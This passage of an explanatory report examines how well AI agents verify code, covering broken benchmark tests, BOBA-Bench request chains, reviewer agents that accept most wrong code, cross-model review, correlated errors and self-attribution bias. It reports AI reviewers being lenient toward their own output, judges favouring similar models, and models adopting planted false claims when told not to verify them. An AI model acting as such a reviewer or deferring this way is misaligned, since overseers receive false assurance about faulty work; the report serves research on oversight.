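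Restricting the available libraries did cause working code to fail. The researchers chose 11 tasks in which the reference solution used a new version of an outside library, and supplied the container with only the libraries that solution needed. The reference solution passed every time, but 6 of 15 other accepted changes failed. All six passed once they had their own libraries. Because the tasks were hand-picked, the results don't show how common the problem is, but they do show that testing an environment with one correct solution isn't enough.

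### Faults that a re-run repeats

Running the same tests again, however carefully, won't catch problems they don't cover. Dan and colleagues found a task to add a cache, a store for data that a program expects to need again. The tests covered only the error cases, so a cache that never stored or returned anything would have passed, whichever container the tests ran in.

Unstable tests cause the opposite problem, because they sometimes fail when nothing is wrong. Suppose the payment service has 200 required tests and each fails by accident once in 1,000 runs. At least one test will then fail in about 18% of runs of the full set. Rerunning the tests until they pass could hide a real fault that appears only when two payment retries coincide. It is safer to set the number of runs in advance, keep every result and run the test equally often on the main branch. In one part of Ding and colleagues'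 study, even a reference solution failed one of its three runs, which made the whole part inconclusive under their rules.

Tests can also be consistently wrong. A July 2026 audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, looked for such tests in the 731 public tasks of the original SWE-Bench Pro. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. Agents investigated each one, a researcher made the final judgement, and 200 were labelled broken. Five experienced engineers also reviewed every flagged task and identified 249 as broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

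Some of the tests gave wrong verdicts. In an example from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the task description asked for one space but the hidden test required two, so an agent that followed the description would fail on every run. Other tests required details the description never mentioned, and some were so thin that they passed incomplete work. The engineers judged thin tests to be the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents that reviewed them put the figure at 4.1%. Agents may therefore be less likely than people to notice that a test is missing.

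OpenAI had an interest in the outcome, since its Codex agent had scored only 31 points on this benchmark in one ranking, compared with 64 to 84 on other tests. But Dan and colleagues, most of whom work at the benchmark's maintainer, Scale AI, have since repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. Not all of these tasks had given wrong grades, and more than half of the repairs were to the grading set-up or the container. In 141 tasks, though, the main problem was a test that required something the instructions didn't state.

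Dan and colleagues checked whether a repaired description matched its tests by giving it to an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution. They kept the repair only if that engineer's program passed the hidden tests. The whole engineering review took 23 people 404 hours, which is too much for routine changes. A team could check its payment tests in a similar way by asking a separate agent to write the service from the specification alone. If that version fails the tests, somebody should compare the failing test with the specification before deciding that either program is wrong. The fault may also be in the harness, as it was when Sion and April's harness called tests without their arguments.

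## How good are AI agents at reviewing finished code?

Re-running the tests shows whether code passes them. A reviewer agent has a harder job, because it must also judge whether the code is right where no existing test covers it. It can accept wrong code, such as a payment service that ties the label to the login session, which results in customers paying twice. It can also reject correct code, which leads to unnecessary repairs and may cause the builder to damage something that worked.

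A single accuracy figure hides the difference between these errors. Suppose a builder makes 1,000 changes, of which 900 are correct. A reviewer that approves everything is right 90% of the time and catches nothing. A reviewer that catches all 100 wrong changes but also rejects 100 correct ones is right 90% of the time too. To tell them apart, we need two rates: the share of wrong code a reviewer accepts and the share of correct code it rejects. Youden's J, a standard measure for medical tests, combines the two:

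**J = share of wrong code rejected + share of correct code accepted − 1**

A perfect reviewer scores 1. A reviewer that approves everything, rejects everything or decides by coin toss scores 0. In the example, the second reviewer scores 1 + 800/900 − 1, or 0.89.

### Twenty requests in a row

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) measured what happens when nobody reviews a builder's work before testing agents as reviewers. Its benchmark, BOBA-Bench, has 280 chains of 20 programming requests each, taken from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Wherever the original developers had changed code and tests together, a language model wrote a specification from the new tests without seeing the developers' code. The new tests became the hidden tests. The developers' code passes all of them at every step, so each chain has at least one correct solution.

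The builder starts each request in a fresh context, with the specification and the project as it stood after the previous request. When the builder submits its work, a grader in a separate container runs the hidden tests for that request and the earlier ones. The builder never learns the result, so if it has made a silent miss, it builds the next request on top of the mistake.

Ten models tried every chain eight times. On average, 51% of attempts ended with a project that passed every hidden test, ranging from 39% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 67% for Claude Opus 5.5. 39% of attempts went through all 20 requests without a miss or a newly broken test. The other successful attempts had missed something or broken a test along the way but recovered by the end.

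Cuadron and Gupta contrast the 51% with the 95% of single requests that agents complete when the code underneath is known to be correct. Much of that drop comes from having to succeed many times in a row. A builder with a 95% chance of completing each request, independent of the others, would complete 20 in a row only 36% of the time (0.95^20), which is close to the 39% of attempts that were flawless. It is more worrying that only 14 to 33% of the tests that failed at some point in a chain ever passed again, depending on the model.

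Builders also damaged their own earlier work. In 23 to 43% of attempts, a later request broke a test that had been passing, usually one from an earlier request in the same chain. For example, GPT-5.6 had to change some decorators (wrappers that add behaviour to a function) and checked the project's history for anything it needed to preserve. The decorators had just been added in the latest commit, which was its own work on request 8. It concluded that nobody depended on them yet and redesigned them, and two of request 8's tests then failed.

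### What a silent miss does to the next request

A builder in a chain might struggle because agents write code that is hard to extend, or because some of that code is wrong. To separate these explanations, Cuadron and Gupta gave builders the same request on top of the developers' code and on top of the builder's own code, after both had passed hidden tests. Success rates differed by less than four points for every model and by about one point on average. Agents' code was therefore almost as good to build on as people's code, provided that it was correct.

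Builders failed new requests much more often when they were building on wrong code. For five models, the researchers compared requests that followed correct work with requests that followed a silent miss. They counted only failures of the new request's own tests, so the old mistake didn't count twice. They then repeated the requests that followed a miss. The only difference was that a message told the builder that verification had failed and gave it one chance to repair its work before moving on.

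| Builder | Next request fails after correct work | Next request fails after a silent miss | Misses repaired after one message | Next request fails after a repaired miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 4% | 22% | 45% | 6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4% | 29% | 45% | 5% |
| Kimi K3 | 10% | 25% | 29% | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 | 17% | 30% | 30% | 12% |
| GLM-5.2 | 12% | 29% | 37% | 9% |

On average, the failure rate of the next request rose from 9% to 27% after a silent miss. Part of that increase arises because hard requests tend to come together. To allow for this, the researchers had three of the models attempt the same requests on the developers' code, where the failure rate was 9 to 19 percentage points lower than after a silent miss. The difference was smallest for Claude Fable 5, and its uncertainty range included zero.

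The last column probably slightly overstates the benefit of repair, because the misses that builders repaired may have been the easier ones. Builders also needed to be told that something was wrong. When three of them started a new conversation on the broken code without the message, they did no better on the next request than builders that continued the old conversation.

### What one message is worth

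The message in these experiments contained almost no information and omitted which test had failed, the output and where to look. When the researchers sent it after every failed request in the main benchmark, average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%. The gain ranged from 1 to 22 points across the ten models, and for three of them it was too small to distinguish from chance.

Repairs also increased the share of chains in which a passing test broke, by 3 to 9 percentage points, because builders that hadn't identified the fault sometimes changed correct code. The extra work took 47 to 294 more model calls per chain.

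Adding detail to a rejection helped more than repeating it. Naming the failing tests once achieved about as much as three bare rejections that didn't name them. GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 repaired about 30% of their misses after one bare rejection and 54 to 59% after eight, with hardly any improvement after the fourth. According to the paper's introduction, naming the tests raised the share of misses repaired across models from between a tenth and a third to between a quarter and a half. Its later sections give a higher range for bare rejections, a third to a half, so it is clearer that naming the tests helps than how much it helps.

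The payment service team could therefore benefit somewhat just from a tester who tries the new version and reports that it still charges twice. The team would benefit more from the failing case that Sion and April's reviewer sends back, which is even more specific than a test's name.

Occasional false alarms did little damage. The researchers used GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra as builders and rejected some of their correct submissions at random. The work still passed after the needless repair round in about 98% of cases. Rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered chain completion by at most two points. Rejecting half of them erased most of the gain from supervision, although completion never fell below the level with no supervisor.

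All these messages came from hidden tests, which a real project doesn't have. The obvious substitute is another agent that reads and tries out the finished code.

### Can another agent supply the warning?

Cuadron and Gupta had each of the ten models review 2,180 finished implementations. Half were wrong, 109 from each model, and each wrong one was paired with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. The reviewer judged one implementation at a time, without knowing which model had written it, and could accept, reject or abstain.

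Each review took place in a fresh container, where the reviewer could write and run its own tests, with up to 60 model calls and 45 minutes for running commands. In 94 to 98% of reviews, the reviewer wrote tests that ran and exercised the code.

| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected | J | Pairs where it judged both correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 0.15 | 18.8% |
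| Claude Opus 5 | 88.9% | 2.8% | 0.08 | 9.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.9% | 1.2% | 0.05 | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% | 0.03 | 4.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4% | 3.5% | 0.04 | 6.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 94.4% | 1.2% | 0.01 | 3.9% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 90.5% | 1.2% | −0.02 | 3.7% |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% | 0.04 | 12.9% |
| GPT-6.1 | 41.6% | 57.1% | 0.01 | 8.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 0.01 | 8.6% |

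Seven of the reviewers accepted 77 to 95% of the wrong implementations, while the three GPT models rejected 41 to 58% of the correct ones. Overall, the reviewers gave the right verdict 53% of the time.

Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-6 Astra were each right about half the time, but they would cause different problems for a team. In the earlier example of 1,000 changes, 100 of them wrong, Opus 4.8 would reject about five of the wrong changes and 14 of the correct ones at these rates, so it would let almost every fault through. Astra would reject about 60 of the wrong changes and 526 of the correct ones. Only a tenth of the changes it rejected would be wrong, the same proportion as in the whole set, so a rejection would be almost no evidence that a change was wrong.

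The GPT models accepted 68 to 82% of their own wrong implementations but only 37 to 52% of those written by other models, even though nothing identified the author.

Running code helped so little because the reviewers' tests were poor. A useful test fails on the wrong implementation and passes on its correct counterpart, but the reviewers' tests did this for only 2 to 13% of pairs. In a smaller experiment, four models wrote tests from the specification alone, and the developers' correct code passed the full set only 30 to 56% of the time. Sion and April's reviewers also wrote a few tests that would have blocked correct programs.

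Some of the code labelled wrong may have been correct. Language models examined the 4,787 requests that the ten builders failed on their first attempts and attributed 795 of the failures (17%) to hidden tests that were stricter than the specification or conflicted with it. If the same share of the review code labelled wrong was actually correct, and Claude Opus 5.5 had accepted all of it, the model would still have accepted 72% of the code that was truly wrong. Other faulty implementations did what the request asked but broke behaviour from an earlier request, which a reviewer concentrating on the current request could easily overlook.

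Reviewers in the study by Sion and April caught more than 90% of the seeded faults, seemingly at odds with these results. But BOBA-Bench's wrong implementations came from builders that had tested their work and believed it was finished, so the easy mistakes were already fixed. A reviewer's score on seeded faults may therefore be a poor guide to its ability to find the faults that a strong builder leaves behind.

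### When the reviewer rewrites the code

Some teams ask the reviewer for a corrected program instead of a verdict. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, tested this on 116 medium and hard puzzles from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming-contest problems with hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions alone, then reviewed their own drafts and the other model's, which makes six conditions.

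The reviewer saw the puzzle and the draft but couldn't run anything. It had to return either the draft unchanged or a new version as the final program, so it couldn't report a doubt without changing the draft.

Whether such a review helps depends on three quantities:

- p is the share of the builder's drafts that are correct.
- f is the share of incorrect drafts that the reviewer fixes.
- r is the share of correct drafts that the reviewer breaks.

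After the review, the correct programs are the correct drafts that the reviewer left working, p(1 − r), plus the incorrect drafts that it fixed, (1 − p)f:

**Share correct after review = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)f**

Subtracting the original share, p, leaves a change of (1 − p)f − pr. The review helps only if this is positive, so (1 − p)f must be greater than pr. Dividing both sides by r(1 − p) gives the condition:

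**f/r > p/(1 − p)**

The right-hand side is the number of correct drafts for each incorrect one. It equals 1 for a builder that is right half the time, 9 for one that is right 90% of the time and 99 for one that is right 99% of the time. A better builder therefore needs a more careful reviewer. If the builder is right 99% of the time, a reviewer that fixes half of the failures must break fewer than about one in 200 correct drafts to do more good than harm.

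GPT-5.5 alone solved 83 of the 116 puzzles. Claude fixed 26 of the 33 failures, so f is 26/33, or 79%, and broke five of the 83 correct drafts, so r is 5/83, or 6%. The ratio f/r is 13.1, well above the break-even value of 83/33, or 2.5. The number of correct programs rose from 83 to 104.

Claude alone solved 106 puzzles and failed 10. GPT-5.5 fixed 3 of the 10 failures (f = 30%) but broke 13 of the 106 correct drafts (r = 12%), so the number of correct programs fell from 106 to 96. The ratio f/r was 2.4, and it had to exceed 106/10, or 10.6, for the number of correct programs to rise.

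| Builder | Reviewer | Fixed | Broken | f/r | Needed to exceed | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 13.1 | 2.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 8.8 | 2.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 2.4 | 10.6 | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Claude | Claude | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 10.6 | 10.6 | 91.4% | 91.4% |

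A reviewer's f and r depend on whose drafts it reviews, so a team can't measure them once and reuse them. GPT-5.5 fixed 64% of its own failures and broke 7% of its own successes, but it fixed only 30% of Claude's failures and broke 12% of Claude's successes. Claude's few failures may have been on the hardest puzzles, which would make them harder for any reviewer to fix.

There is strong evidence that Claude's review improved GPT-5.5's drafts. The evidence that GPT-5.5's review made Claude's drafts worse is weaker. It broke 13 programs and fixed three, which is only just statistically significant. The difference between the two mixed pairings, 104 correct programs against 96, could be due to chance.

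Some fixes didn't involve reviewing the program's logic. In one case that Xiang and colleagues describe, Claude only removed formatting marks that had prevented the grader from reading a program. In another, GPT-5.5 replaced Claude's working solution, which kept a sorted list, with a different data structure that failed the hidden tests. From the examples they read, the researchers suspect that GPT-5.5 tended to rewrite programs where Claude made small repairs, but they didn't count the rewrites.

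The prompt may have encouraged this. Its instructions were to identify bugs and inefficiencies and then write a final program, with no earlier step for deciding whether the draft needed any change. Xiang and colleagues suggest adding that step and keeping the builder's structure when in doubt, but they haven't tested either idea.

Reviewing GPT-5.5's drafts added $0.25 and 74 seconds per puzzle when Claude was the reviewer, and $0.12 and 29 seconds when GPT-5.5 reviewed its own work. GPT-5.5's review of Claude's drafts added $0.16 and 32 seconds per puzzle and made the results worse.

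None of the reviewed combinations beat Claude working alone, which solved 91.4% of the puzzles at $0.23 each. Having Claude review GPT-5.5's drafts cost almost twice as much in total and solved slightly fewer. A team with access to the stronger model might therefore do better to use it as the builder. The comparison covers only short puzzles and one pair of models, which newer versions have since replaced, so it is more useful as an example of how to assess a reviewer than as a guide to choosing one.

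### When the tester can run the code but not see it

*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) describes a reviewer with almost the opposite powers. The researchers gave agents 17 tasks in finite element analysis, which engineers use to calculate how a structure bends or vibrates by dividing it into small pieces. Programs of this kind can run without errors and still produce plausible but wrong numbers.

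In their two-agent arrangement, a coder writes the program and a tester decides when to submit it. Both receive the specification, but they have separate conversations. The work goes as follows:

1. The coder may run its own program up to three times before it must hand over a version.
2. The tester receives a compiled version, which it can run but not read.
3. The tester writes tests from the specification and runs them. It keeps them for later versions, although it may change or remove them.
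4. If a test fails, the tester sends the coder its name and a written explanation, which may suggest a correction. The coder doesn't receive the test itself.
5. When all the tests pass, the tester can approve the program. Only the tester can submit it, and it cannot edit the code.

The researchers used Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra in both role assignments, with five attempts at each task, for a total of 85 runs per assignment. They compared every submitted program with a reference solution.

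| Arrangement | Correct programs out of 85 | Estimated chance that three attempts all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Astra alone, one answer, no code execution | 70 (82.4%) | 68.8% |
| Fable alone, one answer, no code execution | 74 (87.1%) | 79.4% |
| Astra as coder, Fable as tester | 79 (92.9%) | 88.8% |
| Fable as coder, Astra as tester | 75 (88.2%) | 84.7% |

One run with Fable as coder and Astra as tester shows how the tester could help. The task was to calculate how a rubber-like material deforms, and Fable's first version matched a known solution almost exactly. Astra tried other loads and other ways of dividing up the material, and the code failed seven of its 15 tests. Fable corrected one calculation, which left four failures. Astra then moved the whole boundary of the material by the same amount. Every point inside should have moved with it, but one didn't. Fable traced this to a wrong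 derivative, and its third version passed all 27 of Astra's tests and the independent evaluation.

The results don't show how much of the improvement came from having a separate tester. The figures for each model alone come from a single answer, with no chance to run the code or revise it. The researchers didn't run Fable or Astra as a single agent that could do both, but they ran six other models that way in their own simple harness. All six produced more correct programs than in a single answer, by 2 to 33 percentage points. Astra's gain of about 10 points as coder falls within that range, so the ability to run code might account for all of it. Fable's gain as coder was one program out of 85.

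The most consistent single agent, Claude Opus 5 in a general-purpose harness, had a 78.8% chance of succeeding three times in a row. Both pairs did better, but they also used different models. Hamdi and colleagues call the experiment exploratory and recommend comparing the pairs with single agents on the same computing budget.

The task-by-task results suggest that the pairs were good at removing occasional mistakes. On 15 of the 17 tasks, they produced 149 correct programs in 150 runs, compared with 139 in 150 for the two models' single answers. The other two tasks involved a difficult type of triangular element used to model thin plates. On these, the pairs produced five correct programs in 20 runs, the same number as the single answers. In each of the other 15 runs, the tester approved a wrong program.

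A model's skill at building was also a poor predictor of its skill at testing. In a separate exercise, 15 models wrote tests without running anything, and a test succeeded if it accepted the reference solution and rejected programs with known faults. Fable was the best builder, but only 50% of its tests succeeded, compared with 83% of Astra's. The pair with Fable as tester still did slightly better, but only by four programs, three of which came from a plate task that Astra could sometimes solve alone and Fable never could.

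### Reading, running and rewriting

These experiments don't show that running code is always better than reading it. Claude repaired most of GPT-5.5's failed puzzle solutions by reading alone, while the BOBA-Bench reviewers, which could run code, did barely better than chance. A contest puzzle is short and states everything the program must do, so a strong model can check the whole solution by reasoning. A change to an existing project also depends on code and earlier requests that the specification may not mention.

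A reviewer who runs a program still has to know what it should do. In the finite element tasks, the specification described the calculation in detail, and reviewers could also use checks based on physics, such as the one in which the whole boundary moved. Even there, general checks weren't enough. Hamdi and colleagues had language models examine 249 wrong programs that single agents had tested and submitted. In 73% of cases, the models found that the agent had left relevant cases untested. In 70%, they found that it had relied on general properties, such as symmetry, that a wrong program can also satisfy.

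Letting a reviewer rewrite code creates a separate risk that it will break a correct program. GPT-5.5 broke 12% of Claude's correct programs when its version automatically replaced the draft. In BOBA-Bench, the builder decided what to change after a false alarm, and it broke the correct code only about 2% of the time. The tasks and models differ too much for an exact comparison, but one plausible explanation is that a builder can recheck its code after a false alarm, find nothing wrong and keep it.

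The formula gives a rough idea of what a reviewer who cannot rewrite the code would achieve. Suppose GPT-6 Astra builds 1,000 changes, of which 950 are correct. When its changes are rejected, it repairs 45% of the incorrect ones and breaks 2% of the correct ones, as in BOBA-Bench. Also assume the reviewers have the error rates from the review experiment.

| Who rejects the work | Repair rounds | Mistakes repaired | Correct changes broken | Net gain |
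|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 572 | 13 | 11 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86 | 5 | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 |
| Tests that catch every mistake and raise no false alarms | 50 | 23 | 0 | 23 |

This assumes that the mistakes a reviewer notices are as easy to repair as any others, and that a rejection contains no misleading advice. A detailed but false finding might do more harm than a bare "verification failed". Even on these assumptions, GPT-6.1 would need 572 repair rounds to gain two correct changes, whereas reliable tests would gain 23 correct changes in 50 rounds. Cuadron and Gupta estimate that running the hidden tests once costs about a tenth of a cent in computing. That excludes the cost of writing the tests, which the projects' developers had already written in the case of BOBA-Bench.

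## Why do builder and reviewer miss the same faults, and does a different model help?

A reviewer helps only if it catches faults that the builder missed. Suppose the builder misses a fifth of all faults in the payment service, and the reviewer also misses a fifth when tested alone. If their misses are independent, both miss a given fault with probability 0.2 × 0.2, so 4% of faults get through. If the reviewer misses exactly the same faults as the builder, 20% get through, as they would without a review.

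Correlation measures where a pair falls between these extremes. Let p be the probability that the builder misses a fault and q the probability that the reviewer does. Score each of them 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. The product of the two scores is 1 only when both miss, so its average is the probability that both miss. Subtracting pq, the value under independence, gives the covariance. The standard deviations of the two scores are √(p(1 − p)) and √(q(1 − q)), and the correlation, ρ, is the covariance divided by their product. Rearranging gives:

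**P(both miss) = pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))**

When p and q are both 0.2, the square root is 0.16. A correlation of 0.5 adds 0.08 to the 0.04 expected under independence, so 12% of faults get through, three times as many. The reviewer misses 12/20, or 60%, of the faults that the builder missed, although it misses only 20% of all faults.

| Builder misses | Reviewer misses | Correlation | Both miss |
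|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0 | 4% |
| 20% | 20% | 0.5 | 12% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.5 | 8% |
| 20% | 30% | 0 | 6% |
| 20% | 30% | 0.2 | 9.7% |

A reviewer that misses 30% of faults, independently of the builder, lets fewer through than one that misses only 10% but whose misses have a 0.5 correlation with the builder's. This is the argument for using a different model as the reviewer, even a weaker one. But the weaker reviewer loses this advantage if its own misses have a correlation of even 0.2 with the builder's.

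A builder and a reviewer can tend to miss the same faults even if they have nothing in common, because some faults are harder to catch than others. Suppose a third of the faults are hard, and the builder and reviewer each miss 60% of the hard ones, independently, and none of the rest. Each misses 20% of all faults, and both miss 1/3 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 12%, which is a correlation of 0.5 between their misses. Using a different model won't reduce this overlap if the hard faults are hard for every model.

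### Programs that failed together

Engineers faced this problem in the 1980s with N-version programming. In this method, separate teams write the same program, and a computer runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. Some estimates of its reliability assumed that the versions would fail independently.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They all used the same specification but worked separately. After each version had passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

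The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as would be expected if the programs failed independently. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

Knight, Leveson and Susan Brilliant later traced the faults. Some programmers had made the same logical error, which suggests that some parts of the problem were harder than others. Others had made different errors that happened to cause failures on the same unusual inputs. The researchers doubted that small changes, such as using different programming languages, would help much.

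Algirdas Avizienis, who had developed N-version programming at UCLA, and his colleagues disputed the experiment. They argued that it lacked the development controls their method required and that inadequate acceptance testing let avoidable faults survive. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested the assumption of independence, not whether N-version programming was worthwhile. Both positions can be right. A stricter process might leave fewer shared faults, and a majority vote can be more reliable than a single program even when failures are correlated. But multiplying failure rates to estimate the benefit requires first checking that the failures are independent.

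Sion and April cite the experiment as a warning that a builder and reviewer can work separately and still fail together.

### Language models that give the same wrong answer

Different models also share mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues compared models' wrong answers on public benchmarks, including those of 71 models on the HELM collection. Each HELM question had three wrong options, so two models that were both wrong would choose the same one a third of the time if they picked at random. They actually agreed about 60% of the time, according to *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song's study of reviewers from different companies. One pair of closely related Llama models agreed 97% of the time.

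Kim and colleagues found that models agreed more when they shared a developer or base architecture, or were similar in size. More accurate models also agreed more when they were wrong. A team that picks the best model from each of two companies may therefore get less variety than it expects.

The correlation in the formula counts every case where both parties are wrong, whether or not they give the same wrong answer. The difference matters when a reviewer writes tests. Suppose the builder ties the payment label to the login session, the reviewer thinks it belongs to the customer's device, and both are wrong. The reviewer's test may fail, and somebody may notice that neither reading is in the specification. If both think the label belongs to the session, the test passes and the fault stays hidden.

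Polling more models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, though at least one model was right on 98.4%. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right on about 98% of questions.

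Similarity between models also affects how they judge each other, according to *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Goel and colleagues. They needed a measure that didn't count two models as similar merely because both were usually right. In simplified form, it is:

**Similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)**

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If they erred independently, both would be right on 64% of questions and would choose the same wrong option on another 1.3%, so we would expect them to agree on 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.653) ÷ (1 − 0.653), or 0.42. The full measure uses the probabilities the models assign to each option, not just their final choices.

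Goel and colleagues then had models grade other models' answers without an answer key. The judges favoured models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for the graded models' accuracy. They also found that models' mistakes became more similar as their abilities improved. These were exam questions, so the size of the effect may be different for code.

Cuadron and Gupta saw shared failures in programming too. In BOBA-Bench, all ten models completed 16% of the chains of requests on their first attempt, and none completed another 16%. If the models had failed independently, all ten would have failed on fewer than one of the 280 chains. Stronger models completed more of the hard requests, but they didn't succeed on a different set.

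### Where shared misses come from

Builder and reviewer can miss the same fault for at least five reasons, and a fresh context or a different model helps with only some of them.

| Cause | Does a fresh context help? | Does a different model help? |
|---|---|---|
| The specification is ambiguous | No | Only if it reads the text differently |
| The reviewer sees the builder's reasoning | Yes | Not while the reasoning is visible |
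| Both learned the same mistake in training | No | Partly |
| The reviewer prefers familiar output | Partly | Probably |
| The reviewer defers to the builder | Yes, if the builder's claims stay out | Not reliably |

An ambiguous specification can mislead two agents that have nothing else in common. A reviewer can point out the ambiguity, and the same-model reviewers in Sion and April's study often did, as long as they read the specification before the code.

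Withholding the builder's reasoning keeps it from anchoring the reviewer, but this doesn't help if both models learned the same mistake in training. Separate models have given the same wrong answers, which suggests that this sometimes happens.

Models are also lenient about work that appears in a conversation as their own. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to write patches for problems from real software projects and then rate the patches' correctness from 0 to 10. Sometimes the model rated a patch in the same reply or the next one, and sometimes in a new conversation where the patch was presented as coming from a user.

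When a model rated patches in a new conversation, it scored a random patch that passed its tests above a random patch that failed them about 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the model rated a patch in the reply after writing it, and to 89% when it did both in the same reply. Ratings of incorrect patches rose more than those of correct ones, which makes a reviewer more likely to approve faulty work. More reasoning did not consistently reduce this bias.

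Telling a model that it had written a patch had little effect on its bias. The bias came mainly from the patch's position in the conversation, and was strongest when the model had actually just written the patch. A team that tests a self-reviewing agent on other people's code may therefore overestimate how well the agent will review its own.

Khullar and colleagues had models write each patch in a single step, so many of the failing patches were probably easier to recognise as wrong than those in BOBA-Bench. This may explain the gap between their 99% and the BOBA-Bench result, where reviewers in fresh contexts barely beat chance.

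In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of authorship by presenting the same text in different places. They inserted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's own reasoning on an arithmetic or logic task. They kept the cases where the model continued without correcting the claim, then asked the model to check its reasoning. In some versions, they also repeated the claim verbatim as a user message, a tool output or an item in stored memory.

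Models rejected the same claim far more often when it was presented as coming from outside their own reasoning. On arithmetic, Llama 3.3 70B never explicitly rejected the claim in its own reasoning, but it rejected 87% of the same claims when they appeared as stored memory. Claude Sonnet 4's rejection rate rose from 53% to 93%. In ten of 12 combinations of model and task, the most effective relabelling significantly increased rejection, by 23 to 93 percentage points. In a control experiment, repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning increased rejection by only about seven points, so repetition alone doesn't explain the effect.

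Each combination had only 30 tasks, and none involved code. The final answers hardly improved, because the models had often worked out the right answer without mentioning the wrong claim. This limitation matters less for a reviewer, whose job is to point out the error.

*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) suggests that this blind spot comes partly from training on polished answers, which rarely show mistakes being corrected. It also suggests that passing one agent's output to another may partly overcome it, because the second agent receives the errors as input from outside. A fresh session of the same model should also offer some of this benefit.

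A fresh context doesn't remove a preference for familiar output. The GPT reviewers in BOBA-Bench accepted more of their own wrong code than of other models' wrong code, although nothing identified the author. Khullar and colleagues summarise earlier research that attributes such preferences to predictability. Models give higher scores to text they find easy to predict, which includes their own. But a reviewer may also accept its own wrong code because it would make the same mistake again. Acceptance rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

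Deference depends heavily on how the harness presents the builder's claims. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues gave models a false claim on tasks they had previously solved correctly. The models adopted a claim from outside at most 3.3% of the time. When they were given one sentence instructing them to treat the stored memory as true and not to verify it, the rate rose to 70%. A harness that introduces the builder's summary as "verified results" could easily have the same effect on a reviewer.

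Song reports a similar problem in a pilot where a worker, a verifier and a director saw one another's conclusions in turn. The later agents confirmed what the earlier ones had said. The pilot was small and unreviewed, but it suggests that adding agents won't help if each reads the previous verdict before forming its own.

### An experiment with 46 seeded faults

Sion and April tested both a fresh context and a different model, using three small Python services with ten requirements each. They wrote the documents-and-payments service themselves. Two outside models, from Mistral and Qwen, wrote the room-booking and equipment-loan services. Each seeded fault changed a correct reference program in one small way that the visible tests missed and the hidden tests caught.

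Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the builder and the same-model reviewer, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the reviewer from another provider. Every reviewer worked in a fresh context. Five runs of each service gave 230 chances to catch a fault.

| Who wrote the tests | Payments, 14 faults | Booking, 17 faults | Loans, 15 faults | Average caught | Tests that were false oracles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | 77.1% | 84.7% | 93.3% | 85.1% | 0.6% |
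| Claude, from the specification only | 84.3% | 94.1% | 93.3% | 90.6% | 1.9% |
| Claude, with the code from the start | 91.4% | 96.5% | 93.3% | 93.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude, specification then code | 92.9% | 100.0% | 93.3% | 95.4% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.5, specification then code | 72.9% | 91.8% | 90.7% | 85.1% | 2.3% |

Sion and April registered two hypotheses before the experiment. The first was that a same-model reviewer working in two phases would catch more faults than the builder's own tests. The reviewer had a higher average detection rate on 11 faults, the builder's tests had a higher rate on one, and the two tied on 34. If neither had an advantage, a split at least this uneven among the 12 untied faults would occur about 0.6% of the time, so the result supports the hypothesis.

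Most of the 46 faults were easy enough for everyone to catch, so only the rest can show a difference between builder and reviewer. On the two services that outside models wrote, seven faults favoured the reviewer and none the builder, but all seven came from the booking service.

The reviewer helped mainly by testing things the builder had handled correctly but not tested. In the documents-and-payments service, one fault tied the payment label to a login session instead of to the user, and another did the same with the marker that keeps someone's place in a long list. The builder's tests never caught either fault in ten chances, while the two-phase Claude reviewer did so six times.

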